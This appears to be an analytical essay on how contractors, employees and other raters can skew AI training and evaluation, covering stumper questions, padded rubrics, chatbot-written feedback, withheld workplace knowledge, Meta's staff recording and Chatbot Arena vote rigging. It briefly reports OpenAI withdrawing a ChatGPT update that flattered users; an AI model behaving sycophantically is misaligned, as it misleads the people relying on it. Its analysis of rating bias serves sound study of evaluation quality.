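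Labs often want only questions that their model can't yet answer, so contractors have to write "stumpers", requests that make it fail. This gives contractors a reason to want the model to fail, whatever they think of AI. A contractor who also writes the rubric can easily make that happen. Suppose an answer needs 80% of the points to pass, and it meets seven of eight reasonable criteria, or 88%. If the contractor adds two fussy criteria that the answer doesn't meet, its score falls to 70%. Reviewers can remove an absurd criterion but may let a pedantic one through. The model would then learn to satisfy demands that no client would make.

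Contractors usually don't know whose model they are training. According to 凤凰网, projects have code names, and contracts forbid workers to name the client even to colleagues. A former tutor who marks the start and end of speech in recordings could only guess that he was helping an AI hold more natural conversations. This secrecy makes it harder for raters to steer the model, because if they don't know what the system is for, they can't easily tell which answers would serve their interests. It is less of an obstacle for a lawyer writing a rubric for legal drafts.

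### Timers, pay cuts and cancelled projects

Pay varies widely. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) collects these hourly rates from press reports and Mercor's own listings:

| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Google's "super raters", hired through contractors | $18–22 |
| Google's "super raters", hired directly | $28–32 |
| Mercor's machine-learning experts | $70–120 |
| Mercor's finance experts | $60–180 |

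Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $130 each per day, so either many of them work only part of the day or few earn the highest rates.

The advertised rate may not last. The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025) describes work for a large, unnamed data firm that started at $40 an hour. The rate fell in steps until it was $25 for a set number of minutes and about $14 after that, until the task timed out. Workers who ran out of time before submitting could lose hours of pay. Training for new projects was increasingly unpaid.

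Under such a scheme, contractors earn less per hour when they take more care. For example, a contractor might prepare for half an hour without pay, work for an hour at $25, and then spend half an hour checking the answer at $14 an hour, for a total of $32 in two hours, or $16 an hour. The half-hour of checking earned $7, while half an hour at the start of a new task would have earned $12.50. The firm tracked both quality and speed, and threatened to remove people who scored badly on either. But the writer never found out how it measured speed, and a supervisor said that high-quality work was taking too long.

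Some contractors responded by doing unpaid work. Chris, a television writer in the feature, worked under software called Insightful, which logged his activity to the second and prompted him with questions if he stopped typing for several minutes. He switched it off while he read the instructions. If he reached the time limit, he switched it off again, then finished the task without pay.

Chris's feedback was probably better as a result, but the record understated how long it took. Taylor's factory workers did the opposite and hid how fast they could work. If many people underreport their time as Chris did, managers will think the limits are generous and may cut them. A retail specialist in the feature saw the limit for her tasks fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, though her account doesn't show that hidden overtime was the cause. False times would also spoil the trial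 that Ho and colleagues recommend, in which a buyer checks whether workers who take longer do better.

Projects can end without warning. Katya's first project paused after two days and never resumed. On her next one, tasks arrived at unpredictable times and hundreds of people rushed to finish them before they ran out. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed at least 500 of the generalists who trained its chatbot, according to Token Runner. In Gans and Landry's model, dismissal is a weak threat when the job will soon end anyway, so short projects might lead to careless work. But a contractor who depends on the same firm for the next project could lose that work too, which may be why people like Chris work so hard.

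### Why people train systems that may replace them

Most contractors who talk to reporters give money as their main reason for doing the work. Chris had no other income. Another screenwriter, a single mother, said she kept going despite her misgivings because of the pay. An award-winning documentary director had messaged her that the job was like being handed a shovel for his own grave. AI Productivity quotes a contractor who had wanted to boycott a project for Meta but was "not in a financial place to do so". Another contractor asked whether stopping would change anything, a fair question since thousands of others can supply similar data.

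Many of the data workers in the union survey feared being replaced, but that fear doesn't necessarily lead to bad work. Khaleda Khan, a journalist who spent six months training xAI's chatbot Grok, told Reuters Institute that she wondered whether she was helping to make her own replacement. She also described tracing how Grok had reached its answers and correcting made-up facts, particularly about politics and crime. She found that her skills as a journalist carried over to the work, and she may have applied journalistic standards to it too.

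Other trainers doubt that AI will replace them soon. Darius Osborne, who labels AI-generated videos for Meta, told Reuters Institute that the work had shown him how much the systems still depend on people. Bettina Blass spent a year and a half teaching an editing tool to turn press releases into news articles, although her journalism usually paid better. She thinks journalists should adapt to AI instead of fighting it, and a trainer who expects to work alongside the tool has a reason to train it well.

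The work of The Spinoff's writer is harder to explain by self-interest. By the writer's account, the supervisor complained only about speed, although the writer disliked generative AI and had applied partly out of a "know-your-enemy impulse", which sounds like a saboteur's motive. The writer eventually left, partly because of the harm AI companies were doing. Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India who was paid per task, also stopped after finding the work exhausting.

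People who are hostile to AI may quit contracting or never apply, in which case they can't corrupt the data. The contractors who remain are probably less hostile to AI than their professions as a whole, or less able to afford to refuse the work on principle. Employees whose firm starts recording them haven't gone through this selection.

### Feedback that a chatbot wrote

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated how many crowd workers save effort by using a language model. They paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarise extracts from medical papers. They trained a program to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's and recorded keystrokes to see who pasted text in. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. With so few people, chance could move such an estimate by about 15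 percentage points either way.

A larger follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used language models when the researchers gave no instructions about them. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. The machine-written summaries were good but resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use AI, the summaries contained fewer of the essential keywords. A buyer who wants accurate summaries might therefore prefer workers who use language models, but one who wants to know how people differ would not.

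These studies date from the first year of ChatGPT, and later models write better and leave fewer traces. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked Prolific participants whether they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. People may under-report something a client dislikes. Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could take surveys by itself and pass 99.8% of standard attention checks, so passing them no longer shows that a person did the work. His experiment did not measure how many participants were using such agents.

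All these figures come from writing tasks, so nobody can confidently apply the 30% figure to comparisons. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on A leaves no text to analyse. The true share for comparisons could be lower, because clicking takes little effort anyway, or higher, because chatbot use is harder to catch.

Documents from labelling firms show that the problem also occurs in commercial projects. In 2025 *Inc.* magazine reported that internal records of Scale AI's work for Google described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Former contractors said that many of these people got paid because catching them all was almost impossible. Scale replied that it had safeguards to remove such work before it reached customers. *Business Insider* found Scale documents, open to anyone with the link, that listed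 workers as good or as suspected cheats. These lists show that Scale was looking for fraud, but nobody can calculate a rate of cheating from them without knowing how many people it checked.

Time pressure seems to lead some experts to use chatbots as well. When her time limit reached three and a half hours, the retail specialist in 凤凰网 switched off Insightful and asked two chatbots how to change her question so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, had the chatbot rewrite it. Her client was paying for questions that exposed a model's weaknesses, but it may have received mainly weaknesses that models can already describe.

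Labelling firms ban workers from using chatbots to do their labelling, and say they need monitoring software to prevent it. They also warn of "model collapse", in which models get worse by training on other models' output. Developers sometimes train on such output deliberately, so its presence isn't always harmful. The more immediate risk is that the client counts a chatbot's opinion as independent human judgment.

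Detection software also makes errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are machine-written, and a detector flags 80% of these and 5% of the human ones. It flags 80 cheats and 45 honest workers, so more than a third of those flagged are innocent. If cheats learn to disguise their text and the detector catches only 40 of them, a firm that dismisses everyone flagged will lose more honest experts than dishonest ones. Longer time limits would remove one reason to cheat without accusing anyone, though at some cost in pay.

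### A program for copying colleagues

Unlike contractors, employees usually can't choose whether to take part. In late March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, released a free AI agent called colleague.skill. Given messages and other records from the workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk, it could write weekly reports, carry out routine procedures and review code. Within days nearly 15,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026).

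By some accounts the project began as a stunt, but Caixin reports that Zhou wanted to preserve his team's knowledge. According to *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market*, Global Neighbours' repost of the Caixin article, he was uncomfortable when people began to talk of "refining colleagues" and stressed that he hadn't meant to replace anyone. Either way, colleague.skill started as one researcher's project, not as an employer's plan to cut staff. The bookmarks show that it caught people's attention, but not how many companies used it or how well it copied anyone.

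It became famous because it resembled what employers were already doing. Caixin also reported on a student intern at a large Chinese technology company whose nominal job was writing animation scripts. Her real task was to teach an AI to write with a human touch, which often took longer than writing the scripts herself. A software engineer at a cloud company in Seattle said that his team had put its experience into instructions for AI code review.

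A counter-tool called anti-distillation.skill appeared within a week of colleague.skill's success. Global Neighbours' *When Employees Leave Their AI Clones Carry On Working* describes its creator, Deng Xiaoxian, as a developer with a legal background. The tool rewrites documents requested by managers, replacing the most valuable points with what Caixin calls "correct but useless nonsense", while the employee keeps the real version. It attracted more than 4 million views. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers decide which skills to hold back and which standard procedures to hand over.

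In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers share their knowledge if the drawbacks of hiding it outweigh the protection it gives them. Writing a convincing but empty handbook used to take skill and time, but these tools make it quick. Such a handbook is also harder to notice than a refusal, because the manager gets a document of the right length on the right subject and may learn what is missing only after the employee has left.

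The effect of leaving knowledge out of a handbook depends on what the AI does without it. Suppose an expert employee knows that one important customer always gets an extra week to pay, but writes only that the AI should follow company policy. The AI may then mistakenly send that customer a late-payment notice, even though the employee wrote nothing false. An employer could look for such gaps by asking a newcomer, or the AI, to solve old cases with the handbook and comparing the answers with what the expert did at the time.

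There is little evidence that workers corrupt documentation this way. Many of the four million views may have come from people who found the idea funny, and few viewers can have had documentation due at the time. Anyone who did submit an emptied document would also have good reason to keep quiet about it. Withholding is now easy and many people sympathise with it, but how often it happens is unknown.

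Legal protection could weaken workers' motive to withhold their data, because those who trust the rules have less to fear from sharing it. Caixin reported that a court in Hangzhou ruled against a company that had used AI's efficiency to justify a 40% pay cut and a dismissal, and awarded the worker 261,000 yuan (about $38,300). A lawyer told Caixin that training AI on employees' data goes beyond normal personnel management and needs their explicit permission. But it is extremely difficult to prove that a company trained a model on one person's data, so a right to refuse may be hard to enforce once the company has the data.

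### Meta's recordings of its staff

Meta's Model Capability Initiative affected far more people than any experiment on withholding. The company said its models needed examples of how people really use computers, including basic actions such as choosing from dropdown menus. It told Platformer that the tool would record only certain applications. It also promised safeguards for sensitive content and said the data would not be used in performance reviews.

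Staff had doubts about the programme that the company did not fully answer. When asked what kind of privacy review it had passed, Bosworth, the technology chief, replied, "the usual kind?" He advised employees worried about the recording of Gmail not to check personal email at work. He wrote to an employee who wanted to opt out, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Meta didn't run the programme in Europe, where privacy and labour law prevent such tracking. Two days after the recording began, the company announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs.

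In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time during sensitive tasks, but opponents still demanded that Meta scrap the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg defended the programme at a staff meeting, arguing that AI models improve by watching skilled people work. In May, Quartz had reported that the tool collected more data than employees had been told and stored it without encryption.

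Meta suspended the recording on 22 June, about two months after starting it, because the company had exposed 45,000 database tables internally. The tables included private conversations and information about people's performance, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. One employee reported seeing tax and medical records. Bosworth later said a researcher had moved sensitive data to the wrong place and no outsider had broken in, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly.

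The economic models suggest that most employees had little reason to work differently during those two months, since thousands of colleagues could show an AI how to do the same basic tasks, such as using a dropdown menu. Acting together made more sense, and the best-documented resistance was collective. The 1,800 employees who signed the petition were slightly over 2% of a workforce of about 80,000, but more probably objected, since signing a protest during layoffs takes some courage.

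The pause button may have given employees an easy, permitted way to withhold data. Meta could check how often people used it during tasks with no obvious privacy risk, and whether its most skilled staff used it more than others. Their motives would still be hard to tell from this, because an engineer might have been hiding a technique, a medical appointment or a complaint about the recording.

The programme was still suspended in September, and Business Standard reported that participation would be optional if it returned. Optional participation would meet the employees' main objection, but people with the rarest skills would have the most reason to decline, as in the economic models. Meta could pay experts to take part, which would at least show what their recordings are worth. Quartz described the recordings as feeding Meta's AI training, but Token Runner notes that accounts conflict on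 whether any model learned from them. There is therefore no finished system to examine for signs of distortion.

### Customer support workers who trained their colleagues' assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), the customer support study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond that Ekelhart and colleagues cite, does describe a finished system. The system is an assistant that suggested replies during customers' chats. Its training data included labels for which conversations came from top performers, so that it could learn what those workers did differently.

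Weaker workers gained most and began to write more like their stronger colleagues. The most experienced and skilled workers became only a little faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers point out that these workers had contributed a great deal to the assistant but got little from it, and ask whether firms should pay for the data such workers provide.

A small fall in quality among the best workers has simpler explanations than withholding. The suggestions may have distracted them, or they may have accepted an adequate suggestion when they would otherwise have written a better reply. The researchers also found that workers followed the suggestions more often over time. Workers could have done this to deprive the assistant of good examples, or simply because they found it useful.

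Withholding couldn't have affected the first version of the assistant, because it learned from conversations that took place before workers had seen what it could do with them. Those workers were like the unsuspecting worker in Cullen and colleagues' model. The study therefore shows that a firm can turn its best workers' records into a useful tool when they have no reason to hold back, but not that a second round of training, on conversations by people who know how the first one worked, would go as well.

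Even cooperative workers could make that second round less useful, because top performers who accept the assistant's suggestions show less of their own skill in their new conversations. Researchers could look for withholding in problems that first arose after the rollout, such as faults in a new product, where the assistant had nothing to suggest. If top performers solved these problems as quickly as before but explained less in the chat, that would suggest they were protecting what they knew. Shorter explanations alone would not be enough evidence, since experienced staff may just be busy.

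### Looking for deliberate corruption

Low effort is easier to document than steering or withholding because it leaves evidence, such as pasted text, implausibly fast answers and wrong answers to gold questions. It is also less shameful to admit. Many readers will sympathise with a contractor who tells a reporter that impossible deadlines drove her to use ChatGPT. A contractor who said she had marked bad legal advice as good to protect lawyers' fees would be admitting to something closer to fraud, and would be breaking a confidentiality agreement by saying so.

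Interviews on the scale of the Mercor feature would probably miss contractors who steer. Suppose one contractor in 50 steers, and half of those would admit it to a reporter. A reporter who interviewed 30 contractors at random would hear no admission about 74% of the time. If one in ten steered, that would still happen about 21% of the time, so a lack of admissions is weak evidence that steering is rare. Reporters also don't choose people at random, and those who agree to talk may be angrier than average, so their anger is weak evidence that steering is common.

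No public audit or news report has traced a fault in a deployed model to raters who had a stake in the result. The nearest case involves ordinary users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the signal that had limited flattery. Those users were presumably rating what they liked, not trying to change the product. The case shows that human feedback can damage a widely used model, and that a developer who controls the training process can find out how.

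To trace a fault to a rater's stake, the developer would have to know which raters stood to gain or lose, retrain the reward model without their labels and see whether the fault disappeared. Labelling firms know their contractors' professions, but the labs that control the training may know contractors only through those firms. Neither has much reason to publish an embarrassing result. Without such a test, it's hard to tell whether a legal chatbot that sends too many people to a lawyer learned to do so from self-interested lawyers, cautious lawyers or a company that was afraid of being sued.

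## Ratings by professionals and by people who gain from a high score

Researchers can test whether raters are biased against machines without access to a finished model. They can show people the same work under different labels and check whether it gets lower marks when it is attributed to an AI. Some of these experiments used doctors or lawyers, who have a profession to protect.

### The same work under two labels

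Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 265 physicians to review eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but some physicians were told that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The physicians rated the advice and then made their own diagnoses.

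| Change in the rating of the advice | 138 radiologists | 127 emergency and internal medicine physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is wrong | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| The advice carries an AI label | −0.53 | −0.22 |
| Chance of so large a label effect if labels made no difference | 0.1% | 17% |

The AI label lowered radiologists' ratings by 0.31 points more than it lowered those of the less specialised physicians. This gap could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence of self-interest, even though an AI that reads X-rays threatens radiologists more than emergency physicians. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 1,000 physicians to detect a gap of this size reliably. The less specialised physicians also reacted less to wrong advice, and in both groups the AI label lowered ratings a little over half as much as a real mistake did. The less specialised physicians may therefore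 have been more reluctant to give low ratings for any reason.

The label made no clear difference to the diagnoses. Radiologists rated advice labeled "AI" lower but relied on it about as much as on other advice, so their ratings may have reflected their opinion of AI more than their judgment of the advice. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn that opinion too.

A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that the label hardly affected ratings. The researchers point out that participants in the first study had also seen wrong advice, and that people forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a person's. If that explains the difference, the penalty depends partly on whether raters have just seen the system fail.

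Lawyers seem to react to labels too. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024), 75 lawyers and law students rated the correctness and language of legal documents. They clearly preferred documents they believed a person had written, although most expected AI to generate such documents in future. Every participant had a legal career or was preparing for one, so the study can't show whether other people would have reacted less.

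Members of the public also rate AI lower. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or both. The AI label lowered ratings of reliability and empathy by a little under 0.3 standard deviations each, and the joint label lowered them by about as much. The radiologists' penalty was roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The tasks and scales were different, but the comparison makes a large additional effect of professional self-interest unlikely.

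Labeling work as AI-made may also affect how hard people try. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands saw the same three advertising slogans. Those who believed AI software had made the slogans rated them as less creative and less persuasive, and were less willing to write a slogan of their own. About 26% of all participants wrote one, and the AI label lowered the share by 3.4 percentage points.

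A modest average penalty can have a large effect at the top of a ranking. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), AI-generated articles made up 63.6% of the top-rated tenth when raters didn't know about the AI's role, and 24.5% when they did. In the top-rated half, the share fell only from 44.6% to 37.3%. This bias would therefore most affect developers who train only on the best-rated examples.

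### Experts who don't know who did the work

If the AI label lowers professionals' ratings, they should rate AI work higher when they don't know which work is AI-generated. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated answers to readers of a newspaper advice column, some by an AI and some by an expert. On a five-point scale, the AI's answers averaged 3.45 for emotional empathy and the expert's 3.05. The AI's answers also averaged higher for scientific quality, though that difference could be due to chance.

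The largest comparison of this kind is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, from law to retail. The tasks came from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by AI models and by a human expert, typically spending over an hour on each comparison. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or equal to the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

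OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that by April 2026 that figure had risen to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5. These results limit how often graders could have chosen the human's work regardless of quality, because the AI could not have won or tied in those comparisons. Such choices could have made up at most 52% of judgments in the 2025 result and, if OpenAI still used professional graders in 2026, at most 15% in the latest one. Graders could still have leaned slightly towards the human in close cases.

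April's figure is the most recent on OpenAI's launch pages to compare AI with professionals. In July, OpenAI instead reported scores from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which ranks models by comparing their work on the same public tasks. That ranking can't show whether professionals still prefer human work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September included neither kind of score.

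Professional ratings would be more convincing if they predicted what people choose to use. OpenAI's economists found that use of the company's best models grew faster in business departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. But the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 15% of the time.

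### Three reasons for a low mark

Professionals sometimes mark AI down for mistakes that other people would miss. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax benchmark from a company that sells training data, includes the case of Anna, who is deciding whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that she would meet the residence requirement for a large tax break on either date. But it didn't warn her that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale was delayed. Anna might have been delighted with the answer, but a tax adviser would have marked it down. Someone who didn't know the rule might have blamed the low rating on professional jealousy.

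A similar ambiguity affects *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), in which AI models took an exam for candidates for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Human examiners marked the models' answers much lower than GPT-4o did, mainly because GPT-4o gave more credit for logic and the use of legal provisions. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o's assessment was superficial. They may well be right, but examiners who disliked AI could have produced the same gap.

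A general finding that experts are harder on AI than novices wouldn't by itself show that experts' ratings are biased, because AI may help them less. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, reports that experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful in four of five studies. Of 17 studies that measured performance, six found that AI helped non-experts more, and only two found that it helped experts more.

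Self-interest, a general dislike of AI and real flaws lead to different predictions:

| Change to the experiment | If self-interest explains the low mark | If dislike of AI explains it | If real flaws explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the AI's work as a person's | Mark rises | Mark rises | Mark stays low |
| Use equally expert raters with nothing to lose | Mark rises | Mark stays low | Mark stays low |
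| Use lay raters | Mark rises | Mark stays low | Mark rises, because they miss the flaws |
| Give the same raters more to lose | Mark falls | No change | No change |

The radiology experiment varied the labels but not what the raters had at stake. Comparing radiologists with emergency physicians can't isolate the effect of the stake, because the two groups differ in what they know as well as in what they could lose. A better experiment might have tax advisers rate tax advice written by people and by AI, with half of the labels swapped at random. The researchers would tell some of the advisers, chosen at random, that their ratings would help decide whether an AI took over paid work they would otherwise get. That claim would have to be true, or at least believable.

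Suppose advisers whose work is at stake give human advice 7 out of 10 and AI advice 5. They give the AI advice 6.2 when it is labelled as human, so the label accounts for 1.2 points of the 2-point gap and the advice itself for 0.8. If the AI label lowers the score by only 0.9 points among advisers with nothing at stake, self-interest accounts for the other 0.3. The 0.8 could include a dislike of AI's writing style. The researchers could check this by planting the same errors in both kinds of writing and seeing whether advisers penalised them equally.

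The explanation matters for training because the rater in RLHF usually compares two answers that both came from an AI. A general dislike of AI lowers both marks and largely cancels out, but a rater whose self-interest lies in the system failing can pick the worse answer. Dislike does skew the comparison when developers compare AI answers with human ones, or when one of two AI answers sounds more like a machine. The reward model may then give high scores to answers that sound human instead of answers that are right.

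AI judges can show the same dislike. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people and 13 AI models passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* alongside GPT-4's versions, with true labels, false labels or none. Both people and models favoured passages labelled as human, and the models did so more strongly. In a second experiment with 14 models, the bias was about 26 percentage points, regardless of which model wrote the text. Haverals suggests that the models picked up this bias from people, partly through the preference data used to train them.

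Even without a bias against the label "AI", AI judges might be poor replacements for professionals with a stake. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave human and AI research proposals about the same average score, 3.5, while two AI reviewers scored the AI proposals roughly 0.9 points higher than the human ones. An AI judge could mark work down for being labeled "AI" and still favor the way AI writes.

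### Criteria that favour a profession's habits

A professional can also influence an AI system by writing the rating criteria, even if they mark every answer fairly. Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for a tenant's question about a deposit that the landlord won't return. Four of its eight equally weighted criteria are about substance. The answer must state the right rule, the deadline and the first step to take, and say nothing false. The other four reward citing the statute, using the headings of a legal memo, discussing the landlord's best argument and recommending a lawyer.

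A short, plain answer that gets all the substance right scores 50%, while an answer in legal style that leaves out the deadline scores 88%. Training on this rubric would push a chatbot towards the second answer, which is worse for the tenant. Blinding wouldn't help, because the lawyer wrote the criteria before either answer existed. The lawyer may also sincerely believe that good legal answers look like this.

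Some professional habits do matter to clients. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian law exams, a trial attempt to draft a legal document had so many formal defects that the grader called it "not evaluable". A court might also refuse a badly formatted document, whereas a tenant loses nothing if an explanation has no memo headings. To tell these cases apart, a developer could ask the rubric's author what would go wrong for the client if an answer failed each criterion. The developer could also ask tenants to write their own rubric and check whether it ranks the same answers differently.

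Formatting mattered a good deal in GDPval, where graders used their professional judgment instead of a fixed rubric. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Its win rate rose by five percentage points when they gave it a prompt that stressed checking the layout and avoiding wordiness. The professionals' clients, who didn't grade the work, might value tidy presentation just as much.

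Direct studies of how much expert rubric writers disagree are hard to find. GDPval provides indirect evidence, because its graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's work that graders had judged worse than a human's, they judged the AI's work better in 23% of their ratings. People who disagree this often about finished work would probably write different criteria too.

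A developer can reduce the effect of one expert's quirks by keeping only the criteria that several experts support. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote criteria, includes a separate set of 34 criteria backed by a consensus of physicians. But a consensus will preserve a habit that most doctors share, such as referring patients to a doctor too readily.

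It also helps to have professionals take the test. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) describes how Mercor gave 12 junior accountants simplified tasks from its accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on every attempt at the four tasks shown. Either the junior accountants are weak at these tasks or the scoring is stricter than ordinary practice. Testing senior accountants would help to show which.

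Scores for human work are an especially useful comparison when people write the criteria for their own jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks that staff at their research organisation regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models averaged 65% on the organisation's own rubric. The researchers say they applied the standards they expect of human work. If their colleagues' work were scored the same way, without names attached, readers could see how far the AI fell short of a human.

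### People who gain from a high score

Other raters have a reason to be too generous. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. A high ranking is valuable publicity for a model's developer, and anyone can vote, including the developer's employees.

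Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attack on a copy of Chatbot Arena's ranking built from about 1.7 million real votes. A few hundred dishonest votes were enough to raise a model's position. In one simulation, dishonest votes moved a small model up 15 places, compared with one place under normal voting.

An earlier estimate by Huang and colleagues was much higher, at more than 10,000 votes to raise a model one place, or 20,000 near the top. The attacker in that estimate voted dishonestly only when the favoured model appeared, which happens in about one contest in a hundred, so only about 100 of the 10,000 votes directly helped the model. Min and colleagues' attacker needed fewer votes because the ranking formula links all the models' scores, so votes between two rivals can also help a third model.

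Hundreds of votes can affect a ranking based on 1.7 million. With 129 models in the data, each had taken part in about 26,000 contests on average. An extra hundred wins would raise a model's win rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, but that can be enough to overtake the model ranked just above it if their scores are nearly the same. A few dishonest raters would have much less effect on a reward model trained on the same votes, because training depends on the size of the gap between scores and not on which model comes first.

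The site already defended against rigging by looking for bots and unusual voting patterns, throwing out votes when an answer revealed which model had written it, and adjusting for the length and style of answers. It could also limit daily votes from one internet address, which would work better against an attacker who needs 10,000 votes than one who needs 500. Min and colleagues, who had warned the site's operators in September 2024, tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. Their experiments show that rigging was feasible but do not show that anyone had done it.

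Gamblers have a motive to manipulate the ranking, because prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi have taken bets on which company will top it on a given date. If 500 votes could decide a bet worth $10,000, each vote would be worth $20, far more than a crowd rater earns for an honest comparison. At a minute per vote, casting them would take about eight hours. First place may be harder to change than a place in the middle, though, since the leader can be well ahead and other gamblers may be voting for a different result.

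Even when all raters vote honestly, a developer can inflate its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the highest score would still be about two standard errors above their true level on average.

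Developers can also choose the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5 on the company's internal tests of design (50.0% to 35.8%) and data science (40.9% to 34.7%). On an independent index included in the same announcement, Astra scored slightly lower than Fable 5 (61.2 to 62.1). The tests measure different skills, so the contrast isn't evidence of unfair marking. But a company tends to build tests for the skills it is working on, and its model will probably do well on them.

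The risk is more direct when a developer's own staff act as raters. They may own shares in the company, they know their model's style well enough to recognise it without a label, and they know which answers their managers hope to see. Nobody appears to have measured how much this affects their ratings. A developer could measure this by having staff and outside experts rate the same unlabelled answers and checking whether staff favoured the company's model more than the outsiders did.

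A data vendor that wants another contract has a reason to deliver labels the client will accept, and little reason to pass on raters' complaints that the instructions are bad or the new model is worse. Some vendors also rank the models of companies that might buy their data. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gave Claude Fable 5.1 68.6% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.8% on office tasks, each with a margin of error of about five points. A slightly different choice of tasks could have reversed their order, even with the same grading. A vendor may also want all the models to do badly, because it can sell data to fix their weaknesses.

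### Blinding, mixed panels and disclosure

Blinding works only if raters can't guess who did the work. If they take off a fixed amount whenever they think an AI did it, and nothing when they are unsure, the bias that remains is

remaining bias = label effect × (share of right guesses − share of wrong guesses).

If the label effect is 0.3 standard deviations and raters guess right 80% of the time and wrong 20%, blinding reduces the bias by 40%, to 0.18 standard deviations.

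In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, researchers asked senior radiologists whether diagnostic material came from an AI or a junior colleague. The radiologists were right in 26.8% of cases, wrong in 24.9% and unsure in the rest. With the same label effect, these results would leave a bias of less than 0.01. The check adds one question, preferably asked after the rating so that it doesn't prompt suspicion.

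It is harder to hide the source of longer pieces of writing. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* found that physicians gave better advice on medication than ChatGPT, but all three evaluators, who were also co-authors, could reliably tell which answers came from the AI. They may have been right about the physicians, but blinding did little to protect the result from bias. GDPval's graders may also have recognised some models, since OpenAI's often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

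Raters differ in how well they spot AI writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), most of the five raters could partly distinguish 50 AI essays from 50 human ones, but one gave nearly every essay the same rating for how likely it was to be AI. A rater who doesn't notice the difference may not be reading carefully, which is a risk for a developer who chooses such raters because they can't be prejudiced against something they don't notice.

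The developer could instead have an editor put all the work into one house style. This hides clues to its source, but it may also hide real differences in quality, since clear writing is part of what clients pay for. Patwardhan and colleagues did not change the style of GDPval's deliverables. Another drawback of blinding is that graders may check a legal brief less carefully for invented cases if they don't know that an AI wrote it.

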